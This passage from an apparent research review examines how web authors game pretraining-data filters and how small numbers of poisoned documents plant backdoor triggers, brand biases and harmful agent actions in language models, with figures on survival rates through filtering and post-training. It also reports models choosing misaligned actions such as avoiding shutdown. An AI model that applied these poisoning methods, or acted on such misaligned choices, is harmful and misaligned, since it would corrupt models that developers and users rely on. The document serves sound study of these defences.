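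Actual filters also differ from the example by keeping a share of the pages, such as the top 10% in DCLM, so one author's gain can push another's page out. If all authors raised their scores by the same amount, the same pages would get in and everybody's effort would be wasted, but anyone who did not join in would fall behind. Competition becomes more intense when developers also repeat the highest-scoring pages, as Olmo does by including seven copies of its top pages. If those seven copies were worth 7 to an author, a rise of up to 7/4 = 1.75 would be worthwhile at a cost of 4 per unit, which is more than the full range of the score. Seven copies may well be worth less than seven times one copy, but repetition still gives authors a reason to keep rewriting after their pages have passed the filter.

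### Gaming and improvement

In the cases so far, rewriting has changed only the score. But an author who wants a better score may also improve the text by checking the facts, adding a missing explanation or cutting the padding, and the developer should welcome that. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule for evaluating people can lead them to put their effort into improvement. Their main example is a student who can study, which raises both test and homework scores, or cheat on either one, which raises only that score.

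Suppose a quality filter can score text on clarity and sourcing. An hour of research raises both scores by 1, an hour of restyling raises only clarity, by 1.5, and an hour of adding needless citations raises only sourcing, by 1.5. If the filter measures only clarity, authors will restyle. If it gives both scores equal weight, authors will do research, because an hour of research adds 2 points and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. But if each shortcut raises its score by 3 an hour, an author who spends half an hour on each gains 1.5 on both scores, more than an hour of research would add. In that case, no choice of weights makes research the best way to raise the total score.

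Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this pattern is general. An evaluator can induce a given kind of effort exactly when people cannot score better by shifting that effort into something else. If any reasonable scoring rule can induce it, a weighted sum of the features can too. Adding measures to a filter therefore helps only while cheating on all of them together takes longer than doing the job properly. Language models speed up research as well as restyling and citation-padding, so the outcome depends on which they speed up more.

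Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change improvement if it alters a feature that causes the outcome the evaluator cares about, and gaming if it alters only the measurement. To reward improvement, an evaluator has to know which features are causes. A school can be fairly sure that studying causes learning, but a developer cares about how well a model performs after training on a page, and the causes of that are less clear.

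Wikipedia style can get a poor page past FineWeb-Edu, which looks like pure gaming. Yet some developers rewrite text that has already passed their filters into that style, because they expect it to make better training data. Evidence from another scorer, QuRating, suggests that style alone adds little. Xu and colleagues report that selecting pages by writing style hardly improved later performance compared with selecting them at random.

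If some of the rise in a page's score reflects a real improvement in quality, the developer can set a lower threshold. Shrivastava and colleagues study the case in which a page that reaches a higher score also becomes more likely to be good. For a single score, they prove that the threshold with the fewest errors lies between the one for authors who don't respond and the one for authors who only game. In the worked example, those two thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75. If half of every rise is real, a page that starts at 0.375 can reach 0.625 for a cost of 1, and its true score becomes 0.5. The developer can then lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.625 without admitting any bad pages. They also show that a developer who cannot work out this intermediate threshold does better, by their measure, to assume that everyone games than to assume that nobody responds.

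*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that a series of gradually harder tests can make people improve even when gaming is easier, which a single test cannot do. In its model, real skill lasts from one test to the next, though it fades, while cheating must be redone for each test. Over many rounds, improving can therefore bring better results than cheating, even though each hour of it is harder. This would be difficult to reproduce with web pages, because a page altered to pass the filter in one crawl stays altered for the next, so gaming lasts as long as improvement does.

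Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, model people who can comply with what the evaluator wants, cheat by buying a misleading signal, or do neither. They find that the best rule is sometimes to reward only a middle band of scores, because this can make cheating less attractive. A developer that followed this rule would distrust the pages at the top of its ranking. The Olmo developers instead repeated their top-ranked pages most, but they had no particular evidence that authors were gaming their classifier.

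### What honest authors pay

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 made the filter accurate in the worked example, but at the expense of authors whose pages were good enough all along. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average amount that people who deserve admission would have to spend to get it:

*B*(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* with *f*(*y*) = 1 | *x* deserves admission ].

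At a threshold of 0.5, the burden is zero. At 0.75, the burden is 1 for an author whose page scores 0.5, 0.6 for an author whose page scores 0.6, and zero for anyone whose page scores 0.75 or more. If the good pages are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the burden averages 0.25, a quarter of the value of admission. At a threshold of 1, which keeps out all the spam, it averages 1, the full value of admission, and half of the authors with good pages would do better to give up.

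Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever costs rise with the quality an author has to show. Any threshold that is more accurate than the one that ignores strategic behaviour also increases the burden. They recommend choosing a point between the two extremes, depending on how much the institution cares about the people it judges. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution guards itself better. Suppose the cost in the example is 8 per unit for some authors, perhaps because they write in a second language and have no editor. Raising a page's score by more than 0.125 is then not worthwhile for them. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter rejects all their pages between 0.5 and 0.625, although these are good enough.

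Authors who have never heard of the filter fare worst, and they are probably the majority. They don't rewrite anything, so at a threshold of 0.75 the developer loses all their pages that score between 0.5 and 0.75, which is half of their good pages if scores are evenly spread. The formula assumes that everyone responds, and if few do, it does more harm than good. A developer would first need to estimate how many authors are writing for its filter, and there is no good public estimate for current corpora.

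Classifiers that favor certain formats add to this burden. If a DCLM-style classifier scores a reporter's well-written article as low quality, the reporter would have to make up for the developer's mistake by turning the article into an explanation or a set of questions and answers, which might make it worse for human readers.

### Poisoned text that scores well

Spammers want their pages in the corpus, but some producers also want their pages to damage the models trained on it. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether selecting for quality stops such producers. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing assistant further on a small set of examples, rather than pretraining. They mixed 100 poisoned samples into 1,900 harmless ones, used a quality scorer to discard a share of the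 mixture, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the rest. Another model then rated the trained models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

Selection worked well against openly harmful samples. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of the data left only 30 of the 100, and discarding 90% left none. Selection failed against samples that the researchers had optimised to score well and still weaken the model's safety training. Between 91 and 92 of these remained even after 90% of the data was discarded. The models trained on the remaining data had harm scores of 3.30 to 4.01, compared with about 1.7 for models trained on clean data selected in the same way.

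Strict selection can increase the share of poisoned text by removing harmless text. Poisoned samples made up 5% of the original 2,000. After the scorer discarded 90% of the mixture, they made up about 45% (91 of the remaining 200). The optimised samples also survived much better than the others under two scorers that the researchers had not used to prepare them.

These results show what a determined attacker can do with access to a scorer and a small dataset. A web author can download some scorers, including FineWeb-Edu's, but has to influence a much larger dataset. Few producers could supply 5% of a pretraining corpus, and Li, Chen and colleagues found that adding more harmless data weakened the effect, up to a point. The finding most likely to carry over to pretraining is that a quality score does not measure safety. The researchers recommend that selection methods give more weight to safety,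 but Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening too.

### Authors who never learn the result

Unlike a loan applicant, who gets an answer and can try again, a web author rarely finds out whether a developer admitted a page, unless the corpus is open. A page can also disappear for reasons unrelated to quality. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust defence, partly because outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions. Authors who never see the decisions will learn the rule much more slowly.

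*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is one of several works that allow for people who only partly understand the rule they face. This uncertainty makes rewriting less attractive. If an author in the worked example believes a passing score has only an even chance of getting the page admitted, rewriting is worth 0.5 instead of 1. The largest score increase worth making then falls to 0.125, and the right threshold falls to 0.625, which also reduces the honest author's burden.

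Developers also use different filters, so a rewrite that raises a page's score on one may lower it on another. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) adds textbook-style material and selected web pages to the good examples. Wikipedia style raises FineWeb-Edu scores, but DCLM's good examples are mostly instructions and answers rather than encyclopaedic prose (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test DCLM's classifier, so it is unclear whether their rewritten pages would score higher or lower on it.

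Still, the filters have much in common. DCLM, GneissWeb and MiniCPM4 all use OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five as sources of good examples, so an author who knows nothing about the next developer's filter can reasonably guess that a clear answer to a common question will score well.

A producer can also compensate for uncertainty about the filter by publishing more. Unlike an applicant, who normally submits one application, a producer can publish many versions of a page, provided that they differ enough to escape deduplication. If each version had a one-in-ten chance of passing, independently of the others, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of twenty passed. Uncertainty therefore deters someone who writes one careful page more than someone who publishes many low-effort ones.

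## How much a producer's text changes a model

A page that passes every filter may still change nothing in the model. A producer's influence is the probability that its text enters the corpus times the effect of the text once there. With many pages, the calculation needs a little more care. If *K* of a producer's pages get in, and *g*(*k*) is the effect of *k* pages, then

expected influence = E[*g*(*K*)].

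If every page adds the same amount, the expected effect of a producer's text on a model is the number of pages published, times the chance that each one enters the training corpus, times the effect of one page. But text may have no effect until some minimum number of pages enters. Suppose it takes at least ten pages to change what a model outputs about bicycle pumps, and each page independently has a one-in-ten chance of entering. Publishing 50 pages then gives only a 2% chance of success, so a firm that can afford no more than that has little reason to publish any. Publishing 100 pages gives a 55% chance, and 200 gives over 99%.

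### Getting into the corpus

The most detailed estimate of the chance of entry concerns readers' comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, multiplied three probabilities in an analysis they call HalfLife:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters),

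where each probability applies only to pages that got through the steps before it.

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. Posting on real sites could have harmed people, so they replaced the existing comments in archived copies with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. They then applied Olmo 3's filters. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the general rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which left 5.5%. Combining all these rates, about 0.13% of the scanned pages had comments and kept the inserted text through extraction and filtering.

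This estimate, 0.13% of crawled pages, is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the pool of text behind Olmo 3, where Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents. Wikipedia's share is smaller because it is a single site with a few million articles, while comment sections appear throughout Common Crawl, which supplies 97% of the pool. The comparison understates the difference, because most crawled pages never reach the pool. But it also assumes that someone comments on every page that has comments. In a larger count, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account, and if those were the only pages where someone could comment, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Counting documents also overstates comments' share of the text relative to Wikipedia's, since a comment of a few dozen words is much shorter than an encyclopaedia article.

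Advertisers can also place text on pages they don't own, but none of it reached the crawled text. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because advertisements, like the articles of the Chinese network Glassbridge, load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run JavaScript, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text does not become part of the page around it. Only 5.6% of slots put text into the page itself, and this text consisted of Google's automatic topic links and stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

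Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of documents, compared with about 1% for random characters. Ordinary persuasion is therefore more likely to enter such a corpus than the gibberish that some poisoning experiments rely on.

The 0.13% applies to one open pipeline, and websites' protections against automated comments could lower it. It is also a weak guide to pages on a producer's own site. The closest guide for those is Olmo 3's overall pass rate. About 15% of captured pages passed the first rules, before the developers removed duplicates and filtered for quality.

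### A fixed number of documents

The effect of text in a corpus might depend on its share of all the tokens or on the number of documents, and the difference matters more as corpora grow. Early work assumed a share. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining lasts through post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. Depending on the attack, the poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, repeat its private instructions, comply with harmful requests, or favour a product or a false claim in answer to ordinary questions. Post-training removed the compliance with harmful requests but not the other behaviours. The gibberish lasted even when poison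 made up 0.001% of the corpus.

A 0.1% share of Olmo 3's final mix would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than most producers could supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that teaching a model a simple behaviour does not require a fixed share of its training text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

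The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. This influence is count-dependent because it depends on the number of documents, not their share of the corpus. When influence is share-dependent, a producer loses influence whenever other people's text is added.

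The result probably occurred because the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else. More text about cooking or law gives the model no examples of the phrase followed by normal writing, so it does little to weaken the association. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which offsets any dilution.

The figure of 250 documents does not carry over easily to other kinds of text. Graf and colleagues calculate that someone would have to comment on between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus. But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text.

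Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models they had taught to produce gibberish. In a separate test, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on German questions with English answers. The behaviour almost vanished. However, those examples countered the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, which a developer would not know.

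Some triggered behaviours survive ordinary post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action during pretraining and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. They counted a test prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the action. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and used the most effective kind of trigger, the success rate was 93% in a model of 4 billion parameters and 13% in one of 0.6 billion. With a less effective trigger, the larger model's rate was 20% in one run. It fell to about 1% when the researchers cut the poisoned share by a factor of 200, to 2,500 documents, which is still ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish. The weaker effect could be due to the more complicated behaviour or to the post-training.

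### Brand preferences

A firm that wants models to favour its products needs to influence answers to ordinary questions, so it can't rely on a trigger phrase. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rivals from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, such as Citroën and Renault. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one side. They used 40 to poison the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens, and kept 20 for testing. In each test, they swapped the brand names in the answer and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A neutral model would favour the promoted brand half the time.

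At 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% share raised the promoted brand's score by 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After the researchers trained the model on clean conversations, the shift shrank to 2.6 points. A 0.01% share left a shift of 3.3 points and a 0.001% share left 2.3, so a hundred times as much text made no measurable difference after this training. The smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift, and the largest kept under 15%.

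Among models of the same size, a larger share of poisoned text generally produced a larger shift before the clean training. But in a corpus of fixed size, the amount of poison rises with its share, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them matters. Comparing models of different sizes helps. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, a larger model was trained on more poison.

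| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Tokens of poison | Shift before clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models trained on about the same number of poisoned examples shifted by about the same number of points, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, and to level off near 20 points. The results don't rule out dilution, though, because the larger models had more clean text but may also have learned more from each example, and these two effects could cancel out.

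The models were very small by current standards. The 40 short texts must have been repeated thousands of times to fill even 0.01% of a corpus, unlike in a normal marketing campaign. After pretraining, the researchers used only one stage of instruction tuning, while commercial assistants also go through preference training and reinforcement learning, which might erase the remaining effect. The test measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and doesn't measure which car an assistant recommends.

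In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a 0.1% share still produced a consistent bias towards the promoted products and false claims after two stages of post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poison as conversations. Graf and colleagues found that the format mattered. Text without question and answer labels moved their largest model by 18 points, but none of that shift remained after the clean training. It is therefore unclear whether brand preferences fade in larger models generally or only under Graf and colleagues' conditions.

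### Writing about AI

The clearest evidence that the effects of pretraining text can persist through post-training comes from a study of writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better material. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most writing about AI for another. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

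They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted but would help an AI pursue its own aims, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
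|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Post-training did not remove this difference, contrary to Scott Alexander's argument that it will override what a model picks up from essays. But Tice and colleagues added far more text than any essayist could write, about 5 billion tokens during the main stage, including some 2,800 documents for each covered scenario. Making up 1% of Olmo 3's mix would take 59 billion tokens. The 14-point gap between the models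 trained with and without most text about AI suggests that ordinary authors had an effect only collectively.

Stories about badly behaved AI had a weaker and less predictable effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points, and only on the scenarios they covered. After post-training, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, so a producer who hoped to spoil future models this way might end up helping the developer. However, the increase lasted when the researchers added the stories only near the end of base training.

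Timing also mattered for documents about well-behaved AI. In one comparison, a model trained on such documents throughout training had a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. With a tenth as much of this text, added in the last 1% of base training, the rate was 15.2%. A developer can save chosen text for the end of training, but a web author can't control when a model trains on a page.

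Several differences could explain why this effect lasted while Graf and colleagues' brand preferences faded. The added text made up a share of the training data ten times larger and came from millions of different documents instead of 40 short ones. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with misuse, such as dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested for behaviours such as deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap. The researchers trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

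### Clean text that strengthens poison

In all these experiments, extra clean text either weakened the poison or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it strengthened the poison. They fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining.

Their main experiment relies on the fact that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through text unrelated to the trait. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or none. This copy answered in German 72% of the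 time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

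*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, it cannot rise above 25% however much clean data there is.

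The effect also occurs with text other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete 19th-century name. At most 10% of the model's later answers to Michael took on a 19th-century persona. When the training data also included 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, 72% did.

A developer who inspects documents one at a time, or tests a suspicious set on its own, could miss this danger. It is less clear whether the danger would arise in pretraining, where poisoned examples are much rarer. In the number experiment, more clean data weakened the effect again once there was less than one poisoned example, on average, in each training batch. A few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus would be much sparser than that. Removing the names also removed the effect in all nine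 settings tested, so the finding matters for triggered behaviour, not for a firm that wants to influence ordinary answers.

### Payoffs for each aim

For producers who want to inform, the payoff should grow with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appears in the training data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models whose developers added invented facts to the pretraining corpus. Scores on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose roughly with the logarithm of exposures. Going from 10 exposures to 20 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and a producer's first few pages help the most. Teaching a model a set of facts can still take a lot of text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers taught a model of about 1 billion parameters a set of fictional facts by changing 26 million tokens,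 or 0.012% of its training data.

Gwern advises writing about subjects that few others cover. A page on such a subject has few competitors, but a model may lack the background to learn from it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on models that researchers trained further on new documents. The best predictor of whether a model acquired or kept a new fact was how often the fact's subject had appeared in the original training. Models learned little about rare subjects and never learned some facts at all. These experiments updated finished models, so the problem may be smaller when a model is trained from scratch.

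For a producer who wants to persuade or sell, a reasonable payoff function rises with the amount of text, levels off, and is then multiplied by the fraction of the effect that survives post-training. That fraction was about one seventh in Graf and colleagues' largest model. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of the gap between training on ordinary text and training with added positive documents remained (25 of 36 points), at least when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model of the game should treat the fraction as unknown, and probably as something the developer can change.

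Producers who want to degrade a model can try to plant a triggered behaviour, but their documents have almost no effect until the number of them passes a threshold, after which the effect is large. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for making a model output gibberish, and it is probably higher for complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training.

General damage depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

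Δ ≈ *C* ε*ᵃ*,

where ε is the poisoned share. In a smooth theory the exponent *a* would be 2. Training on clean data takes the model to the bottom of a valley, poison shifts it sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a valley the height rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues proved that such exponents can arise in a simplified regression model where rare examples carry much of the information, and they offer the step from there to language models as a hypothesis.

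A producer with a tiny share of the corpus does little general damage to a model, whatever the exact value of the exponent *a*. If *a* were 1, a producer with 0.001% of the corpus would do a thousandth of the damage of one with 1%. A single member of a forum like r/poison therefore has almost no effect on the quality of a future model.

| Aim | Payoff to assume | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Logarithm of the number of exposures | Whether models learn facts about rare subjects |
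| Persuade or sell | Rises with the amount of text, then levels off | How much survives post-training |
| Degrade with a trigger | Threshold in the number of documents | How the threshold varies with the behaviour |
| Degrade in general | Power of the share of the corpus | The exponent at large scale |

None of these experiments varied the amount of rival text on the same subject. Graf and colleagues promoted Citroën over Renault but did not also train a model on pages that promoted Renault over Citroën. The pump example's assumption that rivals split influence in proportion to their pages therefore remains untested.

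## Equilibria when producers compete for influence

If rival producers split influence over a model in proportion to how much they publish, the amount each will publish follows from simple algebra. Researchers have also studied competition between authors under other rules, mostly for search engines and recommendation systems. Others have studied competition between sources that supply numbers to a statistical estimate. These results apply to pretraining corpora only where the settings are similar.

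### A flooding contest

The following contest is an invented illustration, not a result about language models. It adapts the Tullock contest from economics, in which rivals spend money on lobbying and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

Suppose *n* producers want to influence what a model outputs about bicycle pumps, and this influence is worth *V* in total. Producer *i* publishes *xᵢ* documents at a cost of *c* each. If *X* is the total number of documents, the producer's payoff is

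*V* *xᵢ*/*X* − *c* *xᵢ*.

One more document adds about *V*(*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*² to the producer's part of the prize, so it keeps publishing until this amount falls to *c*. If all the producers are alike, *X* = *nx*, and each publishes

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*).

Together, the *n* producers spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With *V* = 10,000 and *c* = 1, two rivals publish 2,500 documents each and together spend half of what the influence is worth, while ten rivals publish 900 each and together spend 90%. As in the earlier game between two pump makers, every producer ends up with the same share as if each had published one document.

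Now suppose that the corpus already contains *B* documents about pumps by people who will not respond to the contest. A single producer then earns *V* *x*/(*x* + *B*) − *c* *x*, and its best choice is

*x* = √(*VB*/*c*) − *B*

as long as *V* is greater than *cB*. Otherwise it publishes nothing, because even its first document would bring in only about *V*/*B*, which is no more than the document costs. The table keeps *V* at 10,000 and *c* at 1.

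| Existing documents | Documents the producer adds | Producer's share | Producer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 95% | 9,025 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 80% | 6,400 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 6,400 | 1,600 | 20% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Producers will flood thinly covered subjects first, because profit is highest there, but they add the most documents to moderately covered ones. On a subject with 25 existing documents, a producer can take over almost completely by adding 475. A developer who looked only for the largest bursts of new text would therefore miss the subjects that one producer controls most. The Ballot Brief took advantage of a similar gap, in search rather than in training.

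The condition for flooding, *V* > *cB*, is the same for any number of rivals, so if 10,000 existing documents deter one producer, they also deter a hundred. When flooding is profitable, competition further reduces the existing documents' share. With 400 existing documents, two rivals would publish about 2,490 each, and the existing share would fall from 20% with one producer to 7%. With very many rivals, the total number of documents approaches *V*/*c*, or 10,000, and the existing share approaches 4%.

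A filter can reduce the amount of junk in the corpus while increasing the amount on the web. If only one in ten of the producer's documents gets into the corpus, each one that gets in costs the producer ten times as much. With 400 existing documents, the producer would then publish about 2,300 instead of 1,600, but only about 230 would get in, so its share of the corpus would fall from 80% to 37%.

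This analysis assumes that influence is proportional to a producer's share of the documents on a subject. If influence depends on the number of documents, as it did with Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase, existing text gives no protection. A producer that needed 250 documents would pay for them whenever *V* exceeded 250*c*, whether the corpus held 400 other documents on the subject or 10,000. Rival text seems more likely to matter for ordinary opinions than for triggers, because it answers the same questions as the producer's text.

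The prize *V* also varies between subjects. A subject may have little coverage because few people ask about it, in which case *V* is small as well. The contest model predicts flooding where a subject is valuable relative to its coverage, and more flooding as language models make writing cheaper. If *c* fell from 1 to 0.1, it would take 100,000 existing documents, rather than 10,000, to deter the same producer.

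### When only the top page wins

Search engines reward authors differently, because most users look mainly at the top-ranked page. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, had 52 students compete for first place in 31 contests, each for a different search query. All but one of the contests had five students. Over eight rounds, the students edited texts of up to 150 words and earned course credit for ranking higher. They could see the previous round's ranking and texts but did not know the ranking formula.

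The students imitated the winners. Texts that lost for at least four rounds and then won had gradually become more like the earlier winners, for example in how many of the query's words they contained. A classifier using only how a text had changed, mostly in relation to the last winner, correctly predicted whether the text won in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for always predicting a loss.

Raifer and colleagues also explain why imitation makes sense. They represent each text as a point on a line and assume that the ranking score rises to a single peak and then falls, but that authors don't know where the peak is. If a text at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the peak cannot be at or below 0.3, so the loser should move towards the winner, and the winner has no reason to move. They prove that this behaviour forms a minmax regret equilibrium, in which each author minimises their maximum possible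 regret, given what the others do. The formula in the students' contest did not have a single peak, but the students behaved as if it did. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), AI agents that write documents imitate winners in the same way, and the documents become more alike.

Imitation can also remove information from the web. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, give the example of a page that covers a common topic, A, and a topic that no other page covers, B. If the page ranks badly for A, its author may cut the material on B to make the page more focused, which removes B from the web. Ranking pages by their probability of being relevant, the standard principle in search, encourages this. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that the principle can be suboptimal once authors respond to it.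 One remedy is to swap two similarly relevant pages at random when the lower one covers more topics. Kurland and Tennenholtz also warn that if a top-ranked page contains false news, its imitators may spread it.

An author who writes for a corpus rarely sees a ranking, but can imitate the pages in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. Deduplication limits how closely the author can copy those pages. The students faced a similar limit because a duplicate text automatically came last.

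The ranking results probably matter more for corpora indirectly than directly. When authors compete for search traffic, their pages become more alike. Crawlers then copy those pages, whether or not anyone was thinking of language models. If the only page about topic B disappears before the crawl, no curation rule can recover it.

### Rules under which competition settles down

When the best page gets all the influence, authors may never settle on what to publish. Settling would require a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises and no author would gain by changing their own page.

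*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) analyses authors who each write one page of fixed length and divide it among several queries. An author wins a query by giving it more space than anyone else, up to the point where further repetition stops helping. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) compares this to the Colonel Blotto game, in which commanders divide troops among battlefields. With two authors and five queries, a pure equilibrium exists only if a page can get the top score for a query by devoting at most a quarter of its length to it.

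Their solution is to add fixed documents that no competing author controls. Suppose a page gets the top score for a query by devoting half its length to it, and the search engine adds documents that together cover each of the five queries with a third of a page. If ties with these documents go to the authors, each author can win at most three queries. In equilibrium, both authors cover three queries with a third of a page each. They share one query, so each wins two and a half. An author who gave the shared query more space would win it outright but lose one of the others to a fixed document.

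Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that the search engine never needs to add more fixed documents than there are authors. They compare these documents to a reserve price at an auction. The existing documents in the flooding contest also discourage producers, but by diluting their influence rather than by setting a minimum. A developer might therefore make flooding unprofitable by adding its own text on a subject, but it would probably need many more documents than there were producers.

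Stability also depends on what authors can change. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) shows that under ordinary relevance ranking, authors who each pick one topic from a fixed list do reach a stable set of choices, whether they want exposure or clicks.

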